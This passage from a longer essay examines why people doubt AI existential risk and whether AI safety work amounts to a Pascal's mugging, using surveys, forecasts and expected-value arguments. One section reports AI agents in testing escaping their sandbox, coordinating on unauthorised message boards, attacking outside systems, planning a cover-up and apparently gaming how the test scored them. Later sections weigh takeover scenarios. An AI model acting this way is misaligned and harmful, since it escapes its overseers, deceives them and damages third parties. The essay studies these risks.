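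O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. They concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people use it.

The two results are compatible, because someone can give a disaster a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3 per cent for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives 10 per cent, or less if any answers fell under several headings. That upper figure is about the same as malicious use,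 the largest single heading, though malicious use would also grow if the team merged it with ordinary misuse.

Critics have attacked the AI Impacts survey in particular. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the previous round framed the question and effective altruists' preoccupation with speculative scenarios. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

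The wording of a survey question affects the answers. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys, along with the selection of who answers. Selection was extreme in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk was about 50 per cent before the event began. The 10 per cent from AI Impacts is therefore rough, and the survey behind it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies.

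The public seems no more dismissive. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 83 per cent of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it down.

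However, poll answers about extinction probably express unease more than considered forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that members of the public on a 2026 panel gave only a 35 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. It would be odd to think that AI will probably destroy humanity but is unlikely to cause this much smaller harm by 2050, although the surveys differ in their samples, wording and time limits.

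People can also believe a forecast of extinction without giving it special priority. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber put versions of Parfit's comparison between near-extinction and extinction to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that survivors could recover from. More of them did when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences or told them that the future would otherwise be extremely good. Many people apparently think first of the deaths, which are nearly as numerous in both cases. This difference is about values and doesn't depend on whether the forecast is speculative.

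Surveys also ask about very different events, which explains some of the spread in the published figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks against a threshold such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
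| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | A given AI risk causes, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI Impacts survey, late 2024, as Portfolio reports it | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |

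### Other dangers that nobody has observed

The sceptics' broader views somewhat support the diagnosis. In a forecasting tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, generalist forecasters and specialists disagreed widely about key risks to humanity. The institute then studied the disagreement over AI more closely and found that people who doubted AI risk tended to assume that the world changes slowly. That assumption would lower a person's estimate of the risk of any sudden catastrophe.

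But superforecasters, who made up most of the doubters in that study, are willing to predict things that have never happened. In the table above, they give an AI disaster a higher chance than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group expects AI to succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

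A person could distrust long theoretical arguments and still accept those forecasts, because the forecasts mostly extend trends people have already measured. But anyone who disliked speculation in general would presumably hesitate over both.

The 2026 panel's written reasons support the same conclusion. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Experts who gave AI a smaller share argued that other causes were substantial dangers in their own right, so they were discounting AI relative to other catastrophes that have not happened either. Thorstad takes a similar position, crediting effective altruists with warning about pandemics.

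### The argument or its premises

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* provides the most direct evidence on what doubters object to. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

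The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not billions of people living under permanent oppression. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, though what the sceptics told them was not always the reason.

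Part of the explanation fits the diagnosis well. The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive and doubted that arguments with many steps help predict the future, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The worried group gave more weight to theory.

The two groups also disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. A person could change their mind about any one of these premises without changing their attitude to speculation.

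The sceptics accepted much of what outsiders might call science fiction. Their median forecast gave AI a 90 per cent chance of outperforming people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88 per cent. They also gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, compared with the worried group's 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

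Some of the sceptics did not think their low estimates were a reason to ignore the problem. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another wrote that a 1 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

The sceptics' final estimate is slightly higher than the baseline risk of 0.1 per cent that Greaves and MacAskill used for the billion-dollar choice. If a billion dollars would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes, it would have a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of preventing one on the sceptics' estimate, and a 1 in 500 chance on the worried group's. A donor who accepted the sceptics' estimate and still preferred malaria nets would need a reason other than that estimate, such as doubt that the money would reduce the risk by 1 per cent.

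These 22 people were hand-picked, so the group cannot show how common each kind of doubt is. O'Donovan and colleagues have a much larger sample but a cruder measure. Just over half of their researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, is inevitable. About 5 per cent of these believers named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of the non-believers. Ten per cent of the non-believers named hype, compared with 2 per cent of the believers. Worry about existential risk or alignment therefore goes with believing that AGI is inevitable, but some people might reject that belief because they distrust speculation.

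Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought that people know far too little to estimate it. If reluctance to estimate speculative risks explained the dismissal of AI risk, we would expect doubters to object to estimating it at all, but only the third group does.

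### Doubts about the technology

Some of the best-known sceptics have technical reasons. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good model of the physical world and cannot plan well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers them unreliable, but he also signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Someone can doubt today's methods and still take AI risk seriously, since people can misuse unreliable systems or trust them too much, and someone may invent better ones.

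Many researchers doubt that current approaches will produce AGI but still find it plausible that AI will pose a major risk. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. About 52 per cent thought that AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, but 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 8 per cent found it not at all plausible.

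Thorstad offers the most developed argument of this kind in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute. His target is the claim that AI will learn to improve its own intelligence, that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude, and that humanity's fate will afterward depend on such systems. He gives five reasons for doubt:

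1. Sustained growth at an accelerating rate is an extraordinary claim, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one.
3. A process can go no faster than its slowest part. If a tenth of the work cannot speed up at all, for example, no improvement elsewhere can make the whole more than ten times faster.
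4. Physical limits eventually bind. The smallest transistors are about ten atoms across, and chip factories have become enormously expensive.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 33-millionfold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also thinks the arguments in favour are weak. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that a small advantage in design ability, such as Alan Turing's over an average person, can produce something as important as the computer. Thorstad replies that one observation from the early days of computing cannot show that growth would continue. Bostrom's version requires AI to become rapidly easier to improve as it becomes more capable, but Thorstad thinks the past fifty years suggest the reverse.

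In the discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that diminishing returns do not rule out acceleration, because AI systems could add research effort faster than the problems get harder. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose each doubling of AI's abilities needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do each month. The next doubling then takes only three-quarters as long. If the first takes 12 months, the following ones take 9, 6.75 and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to just 48 months:

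12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48

If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, each takes 25 per cent longer, and progress slows down. So Thorstad's second reason is not enough on its own. His bottlenecks and physical limits would eventually end the doubling, but perhaps only after AI had far surpassed people. Thorstad told another commenter that brief acceleration would resemble the growth of the world's population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. Whether the comparison holds depends on how far ahead a machine must be before people lose control, which neither side has measured.

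Of his five reasons, only the first resembles a general reluctance to believe strange things, and it only sets a low starting credence. The other four are claims about research and engineering that evidence could overturn. He also concludes only that people should worry less about AI to the extent that their worry depends on an intelligence explosion, and some routes to disaster do not need one.

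### Hype, money and distrust

AI researchers also have a history of broken promises. Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar, notes that they have made bold predictions since the field began. Of the researchers who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5.1 per cent named hype as their main worry and 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Someone who has seen several waves of excitement pass may discount predictions of doom for the same reason they discount predictions of utopia. This resembles the diagnosis, but the doubt comes from the record of one field, and the same person might readily believe an astronomer's predictions.

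Money and careers could also explain some of the dismissal. A researcher whose income and self-respect depend on building AI has an obvious motive to reject the idea that it might kill everyone. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But self-interest doesn't explain why some of the most alarming estimates come from people at the leading companies. Critics sometimes answer that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. Since there could be a commercial motive for either opinion, working for an AI company is a poor guide to whether someone is right.

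Other critics distrust the people who warn about AI risk. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing, corporate interests and the ideology of effective altruism. He complains that scholars of existential risk favor AI dangers over calamities for which there is plenty of data. He fits the diagnosis better than any other critic here, because he objects to the speculation itself. Yet he also disputes a premise of the case for AI risk, arguing that there is no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would end up with domination as its ultimate purpose.

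His suspicion has some basis. The same network of donors and researchers produced many of the arguments and paid for some of the studies, including the one that compared sceptics with worried specialists. That is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the claims false. Sceptics may also be following people they trust. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030.

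Distrust and reluctance lead people to react differently to a well-documented demonstration of AI risk. Someone who was waiting for evidence should accept it, but someone who distrusts the messengers will want to know who is reporting it and what they gain.

### What the events of 2026 changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on message boards they had built without permission, where they planned the attack and how to cover it up. METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that about 700 of them joined the attack and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by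 their own agents. In September, OpenAI paused some of its training, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower progress on the most advanced AI.

The economist Joshua Gans is the clearest convert. In *It's worse* (Gans 2026), he recalls that he had been an optimist who thought stories of runaway AI doubtful but not completely implausible. He had argued that people should wait for evidence of harm before slowing a useful technology, and then act. After reading the analysis of the Hugging Face attack, he wrote that that moment had come much faster than he had imagined.

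In *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, December 2026), a guest columnist who used to develop software is disturbed that programs could escape a test environment, which developers once thought impossible without help. But the columnist still finds many of the doom scenarios unpersuasive and thinks that every generation expects some technology to save or destroy humanity.

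Most of the people who made news were already worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control very soon. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several other estimates:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.
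- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, with no date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These figures estimate different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 per cent within a decade a reasonable estimate but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

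Some critics were suspicious of the warnings. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who has built and researched AI, interpreted the September headlines through the ideologies of the technology industry. Someone who mainly distrusts the messengers would probably react this way.

There is no good measurement of how doubters as a whole reacted. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its 2026 estimates in May and June, just before the attack. The Cybernews survey came afterward but did not repeat an earlier question. Accounts of individual conversions are a biased sample, because people who change their minds have more reason to write about it than people who don't.

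A sceptic could also respond as the diagnosis predicts and still look unmoved. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how much a very informative event might change the estimate of someone who starts at 1 per cent. If the event happens, which this sceptic thought 20 per cent likely, the estimate rises to about 3.4 per cent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4 per cent. Even after more than tripling their estimate, the sceptic could truthfully say that the doom scenarios do not persuade them.

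An alarming event can even lower a reasonable estimate of the risk if it provokes a strong response. Six members of the worried group in the 2023 project lowered their estimates, and three said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after GPT-4 was released. Some members of the 2026 panel likewise expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a huge one could happen.

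### What is still speculative

The events of 2026 bear on only some of the premises that divided sceptics from worried specialists in 2023. They show that AI agents can pursue aims their makers did not intend, cooperate in large numbers and attack outside systems, and they provide some evidence of how companies respond. But they don't show that AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, and The Nation notes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. The attack is therefore little evidence against Thorstad's argument about how fast intelligence can grow.

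Nobody has seen an AI system keep control of important resources while people made a determined effort to shut it down. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her informed judgement is about the abilities the agents displayed, but a full takeover would also require holding out against governments and companies that know what is happening.

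*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even the collapse of civilisation would not by itself cause extinction. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI that destroyed global institutions would need another way to kill the survivors. An engineered disease could be one, but no one has observed an AI system produce anything like this. A permanent loss of control would not require killing everyone, but predicting one adds the claim that the loss would last forever, which no event so far could confirm.

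The attack gives a donor with a billion dollars a reason to raise their estimate of the baseline risk somewhat. It also gives researchers real failures to study, which makes work on controlling AI agents less speculative than it was in 2021. But it provides almost no evidence that a billion dollars would prevent 1 per cent of AI catastrophes.

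## Pascal's mugging, and whether work on AI risk is a case of it

A donor who spends a billion dollars for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe will almost certainly fail. Critics compare this donor to the victim of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007 and Nick Bostrom rewrote as a dialogue in 2009.

### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal’s Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. If he doesn't get it, he says, he will use magic powers from outside our world to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out. One arrow means an ordinary power, and each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

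- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = a tower of powers of three, 7,625,597,484,987 levels high

The universe doesn't contain enough atoms to write out even the third number in ordinary digits, and the stranger's number has one more arrow than that.

Almost everyone would think the mugger was lying, but the expected value of paying him depends on how small a probability they give to his telling the truth. Yudkowsky used a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more probable, in which each bit (binary digit) added to the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. Twenty extra bits therefore make a hypothesis about a million times less probable.

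If the stranger had to write out his number in full, this penalty would offset any increase in it, because each extra digit would make the number ten times larger and the claim about ten times less probable. But an extra arrow adds only a few bits to the claim, and it can turn 7.6 trillion people into a number nobody could write out in full. The credence falls by a modest factor while the number of lives increases by far more, so the case for paying gets stronger as the threat grows.

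The stranger might also kill those people if he does get the money, but this possibility cancels the original threat only if the two are exactly equally likely. With so many lives at stake, the slightest difference between the two chances decides the matter. A commenter added that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky's real concern was that an AI that only did the calculation would pay the stranger, whereas a person would laugh at him. He had no satisfactory solution, and said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

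The dialogue by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, uses much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return ten times its value the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000. The mugger therefore offers 2,000 times the value, which would make the deal worth two wallets on average. Pascal replies that he finds the bigger promise much less credible, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers happy days of life instead of money:

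1. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who counts a thousand happy days as exactly a thousand times as good as one.
2. Pascal gives a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) chance that the mugger has the powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes.
3. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days.
4. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the wallet.

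Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. He can't appeal to doubts about infinity, because every number in the deal is finite.

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger never objects when Pascal lowers his credence for the larger sum of money. Pascal could have kept lowering it, and he would be safe if his credence in a promise of any number of happy days were always less than one divided by that number. His mistake was to settle on a single credence for every promise, whatever its size, before he heard the offer. Yudkowsky later wrote that he would give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10^18 chance of having such powers, so Bostrom's mugger would not tempt him. He thinks the problem arises only with numbers that grow much faster, as they do in up-arrow notation.

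### The charge against AI safety

People who call AI safety a Pascal's mugging mean that its supporters ask for real sacrifices in return for a minute chance of an enormous good. Bostrom's calculation about existential risk, with 10^52 future lives and a 10^−20 reduction in risk, closely resembles the mugger's. In a more recent dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than on magic.

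The usual reply is that the probabilities in AI safety are not tiny. Robert Wiblin, known for the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in 2015 that most people who work on AI think they have a low but real chance of affecting the outcome, as a voter or a malaria researcher does. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, warns that readers tend to read "nonzero" risk as very small. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent and says he is not making a Pascalian argument.

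In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the essayist describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and occasionally 99. Nobody gave a chance of one in a sextillion and then appealed to the septillions of people who might live in the future. The essayist's own guess is about 1 per cent.

Yudkowsky now regrets inventing the term, because people use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not anyone thinks the probability is low. The EA Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* also calls this usage incorrect.

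A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* thinks the essay answers the wrong objection. For the commenter, the tiny probability is the chance that septillions of people will ever live, which a high risk of extinction makes even smaller. This is a fair criticism of arguments that depend on those future people, but not of the claim that a 10 per cent risk to everyone now alive deserves attention.

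### Thornley's coin

Most of the percentages in that reply are estimates of the baseline risk. In an April 2026 post titled *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who also works on AI alignment, explained why they don't answer the charge. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

In his story, everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time. Heads sends everyone to heaven, and tails sends everyone to hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You give him a 1 in a bajillion chance of telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent.

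Nobody should find that answer convincing. The baseline risk is high, but paying the stranger barely changes it. The offer is a mugging because the probability of making a difference is tiny, so defenders of AI safety have to argue that their work has a large enough probability of making a difference.

Thornley thinks his readers could influence what happens with AI. He says that they are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, and that events are still open enough for such influence to matter. His estimate has much weaker support than his correction, because influence usually weakens at every link in the chain, and a great many other people are just as close and want other things.

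One commenter replied that people who cite a high baseline risk are often discussing what governments or the world should do, and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley accepted that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated when discussing a government or the whole world, but he thinks it is far too doubtful for that when discussing one person's career.

Another commenter pointed out that small contributions can add up. Suppose ten million people can each give up a wallet to reduce the risk of a disaster by 1 in 100 million. If they all ignore such small chances, they will keep their wallets, but the risk will be ten percentage points higher than if they had all given them up.

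The argument works only if the contributions add up. In the alley, the doubt is about whether the stranger can control the coin at all, and if he can't, ten million wallets will achieve no more than one. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, an extra dollar raises the chance of success only slightly. He would call AI safety a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working. So a critic who makes this charge has to argue that the whole project is very unlikely to work, not just that each contributor's part in it is small.

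### One person's share

A contributor's probability of making a difference is the product of three numbers:

baseline risk × share of the risk that everyone's further work would avert × contributor's share of that work

Suppose the baseline risk is 10 per cent, further work would avert a tenth of it, and 10,000 people share the work equally. Each of them then has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 1 in a million chance of making a difference. The chance falls to about 1 in 83 million if the baseline risk is 0.12 per cent, the median sceptic's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. These are averages, and a newcomer's chance is probably smaller because earlier workers will usually have taken the most promising work.

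Wiblin's 2015 post is one defence of AI safety that Thornley's correction doesn't touch, because it includes an estimate of this kind. He describes what someone in the field might believe:

1. There is a 10 per cent chance that people will create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, within a hundred years.
2. There is a 30 per cent chance that the safety problem can be solved if people work on it harder and earlier.
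3. Five suitable people who spend their careers on it would add 1 per cent of that 30 per cent, or 0.3 percentage points.
4. The team therefore has a 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.03 per cent chance of making the AI significantly safer, and each member's share is 0.006 per cent, or about 1 in 17,000.

Wiblin thought the third step reasonable because the whole field was then equivalent to about 25 people, so five more would have increased the total effort by 20 per cent. The same calculation should give a lower number for someone joining a much larger field. The result is also the chance of making a superintelligence better aligned with human values, not of averting a catastrophe, since an AI with an unsolved safety problem might still do no great harm. Wiblin said it was completely reasonable to think his numbers far too optimistic, but that critics should then argue about the numbers instead of calling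 the work a mugging.

A career looks much less influential at Greaves and MacAskill's rate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe per billion dollars spent. Suppose a researcher costs $150,000 a year for forty years, or $6 million. If the effect is proportional to spending, the career has about a 1 in 17 million chance of averting catastrophe, a thousand times smaller than Wiblin's figure. The lower baseline risk, 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, accounts for a factor of 100. The remaining factor of 10 arises because the same money is assumed to remove a smaller share of the risk.

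For a donor who gives $10,000, the proportional share is 1 in 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that few, if any, sensible everyday decisions rely on such a small chance. They therefore allow that the worry about tiny probabilities may apply to individuals but not to society, though they suspect our intuitions about such probabilities are unreliable.

### The grounds for 1 in 100,000

For the baseline risk, Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 leading AI researchers and another of people at a conference on global catastrophes. The median answer in both was 5 per cent. They say that expert judgement generally falls between 1 and 10 per cent, and they use 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the bottom of that range. The median of 10 per cent in the latest AI Impacts survey makes their figure look even more cautious.

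The estimate that a billion dollars would prevent 1 per cent of catastrophes is based on the neglect of the field and on two kinds of work the money could fund: research on making AI systems do what people intend, and policy work on cooperation between countries and companies. These are reasons to expect some effect, but a donor can't tell from them whether to expect 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

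Greaves and MacAskill partly defend their estimate by asking how pessimistic someone would have to be to prefer malaria nets. In their example, the baseline risk is 0.001 per cent, a billion dollars averts 0.001 per cent of it, and only 10^14 people will ever live in the future. The chance of preventing a catastrophe is then 1 in 10 billion, and nets do more good. They consider this combination unreasonable, though they admit the point is contentious. Because they count so many future people, their estimate could be much too high without changing their conclusion, but this is not evidence that the chance is 1 in 100,000.

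They put the risk of extinction from a pandemic over the next century at about 1 in 22,000, and cite an estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by at least 1 per cent. That is roughly a 1 in 550 million chance of preventing extinction per billion dollars, so their AI figure is about 5,000 times higher. The higher baseline risk of AI accounts for a factor of about 22. The remaining factor of 250 comes from assuming that $1 billion would reduce AI risk by the same proportion as $250 billion would reduce pandemic risk.

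There are reasons to expect a large gap. The $250 billion is the top of the range of expected costs and would pay for very broad improvements to health care, while Greaves and MacAskill assume that the AI money is carefully targeted. Still, most of AI's advantage in this comparison comes from the input with the least evidence.

### Everyday odds

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues that a chance of one in a million or more should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging, because people routinely take precautions against risks that small. The table shows several of these chances on one scale.

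| Action | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
| One career in AI safety, on Wiblin's 2015 figures | about 1 in 17,000 |
| A billion dollars spent on AI risk | at least 1 in 100,000 |
| One vote in an election with 10 million voters | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| A pilot's preparation for engine failure on one flight | below 1 in 1 million |
| One career in AI safety, at the billion-dollar rate | about 1 in 17 million |
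| A seat belt on a one-mile drive | about 1 in 1 billion |
| $10,000 given to reduce AI risk | about 1 in 10 billion |
| A wallet given to Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

Lewis's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Even so, airlines use planes that can fly on one engine, and pilots practise in simulators for an engine failure and plan for one before every take-off. Most people admire this diligence, and nobody considers it a case of Pascal's mugging.

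The one in a million here is the risk that remains with all these precautions in place, not the probability that a particular precaution makes a difference. As Lewis acknowledges, a pilot who skips the briefing will probably be fine. In a similar example, Greaves and MacAskill note that driving 500 miles carries a one in a million risk of death. A seat belt removes only part of that risk. These examples support acting on chances even smaller than Lewis's threshold, at least when acting takes little effort.

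Whether an action passes a fixed threshold also depends on how people divide up their actions. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road once without looking both ways carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who did this every day for eighty years would have about a 1 in 5 chance of being seriously injured at least once. If we divided a precaution into small enough pieces, every piece would fall below the threshold, even if the whole precaution was worth taking. Lewis therefore suggests that a precaution should pass if at least one reasonable way of dividing it gives a chance above one in a million. A $10,000 gift falls below that threshold on its own but passes when counted as part of a billion-dollar effort.

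Asteroids are a harder case for a threshold. Lewis puts the chance of a "planet killer" collision at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that someone is working on the problem. But his figure is again a baseline risk. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will hit Earth in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would remove a twentieth of that risk. On these figures, spending up to $1.2 billion to find the remaining asteroids of that size would have about a 1 in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction.

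A commenter on Lewis's post suggested that this search seems sensible and paying the mugger does not because astronomers can calculate the odds from observations, while the mugger's victim more or less makes them up. By that standard, the 1 in 100,000 estimate for AI is more suspect than the 1 in 300 billion estimate for asteroids. When the evidence for an estimate is thin, Lewis would rather lower it, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then take the lower number at face value.

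Most of these everyday precautions also take little time or money. Fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds, whereas a billion dollars for work on AI risk could save well over 100,000 lives if spent on malaria nets instead. A donor can therefore deny that such work is a case of Pascal's mugging and still prefer to fund the nets. Lewis agrees that whether reducing existential risk is the best thing to do depends on how much the future is worth and on what other causes can achieve.

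### Work that may not help

Bram Cohen, who invented BitTorrent, compares organisations that study AI safety without building AI to Pascal's mugger. In his version, a man who claims to be a stranded alien asks for $20 to repair his ship and promises to return with enough wealth to create a utopia. Cohen points out that if everyone on a planet accepted such offers, con artists would soon have all its resources. He would ask for evidence first, at least so that he would still have money to give a real alien.

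Cohen says that the safety organisations likewise ask for money and have achieved practically nothing. He also calls it speculation that AI will inevitably bring disaster and that any work on AI only hastens it. He thinks the opposite claims are just as plausible. AI might bring a utopia that we should want as soon as possible, or researchers who build AI with a focus on safety might delay a disaster by decades. He prefers this safety-focused work because it also deals with harms that AI causes today.

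If he is right about the safety organisations, their work would avert a share of the risk close to zero, so a higher baseline risk would hardly raise the work's expected value. But he gives no evidence that the opposing claims are equally probable, and he doesn't apply his doubts to the work he prefers, even though that work could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

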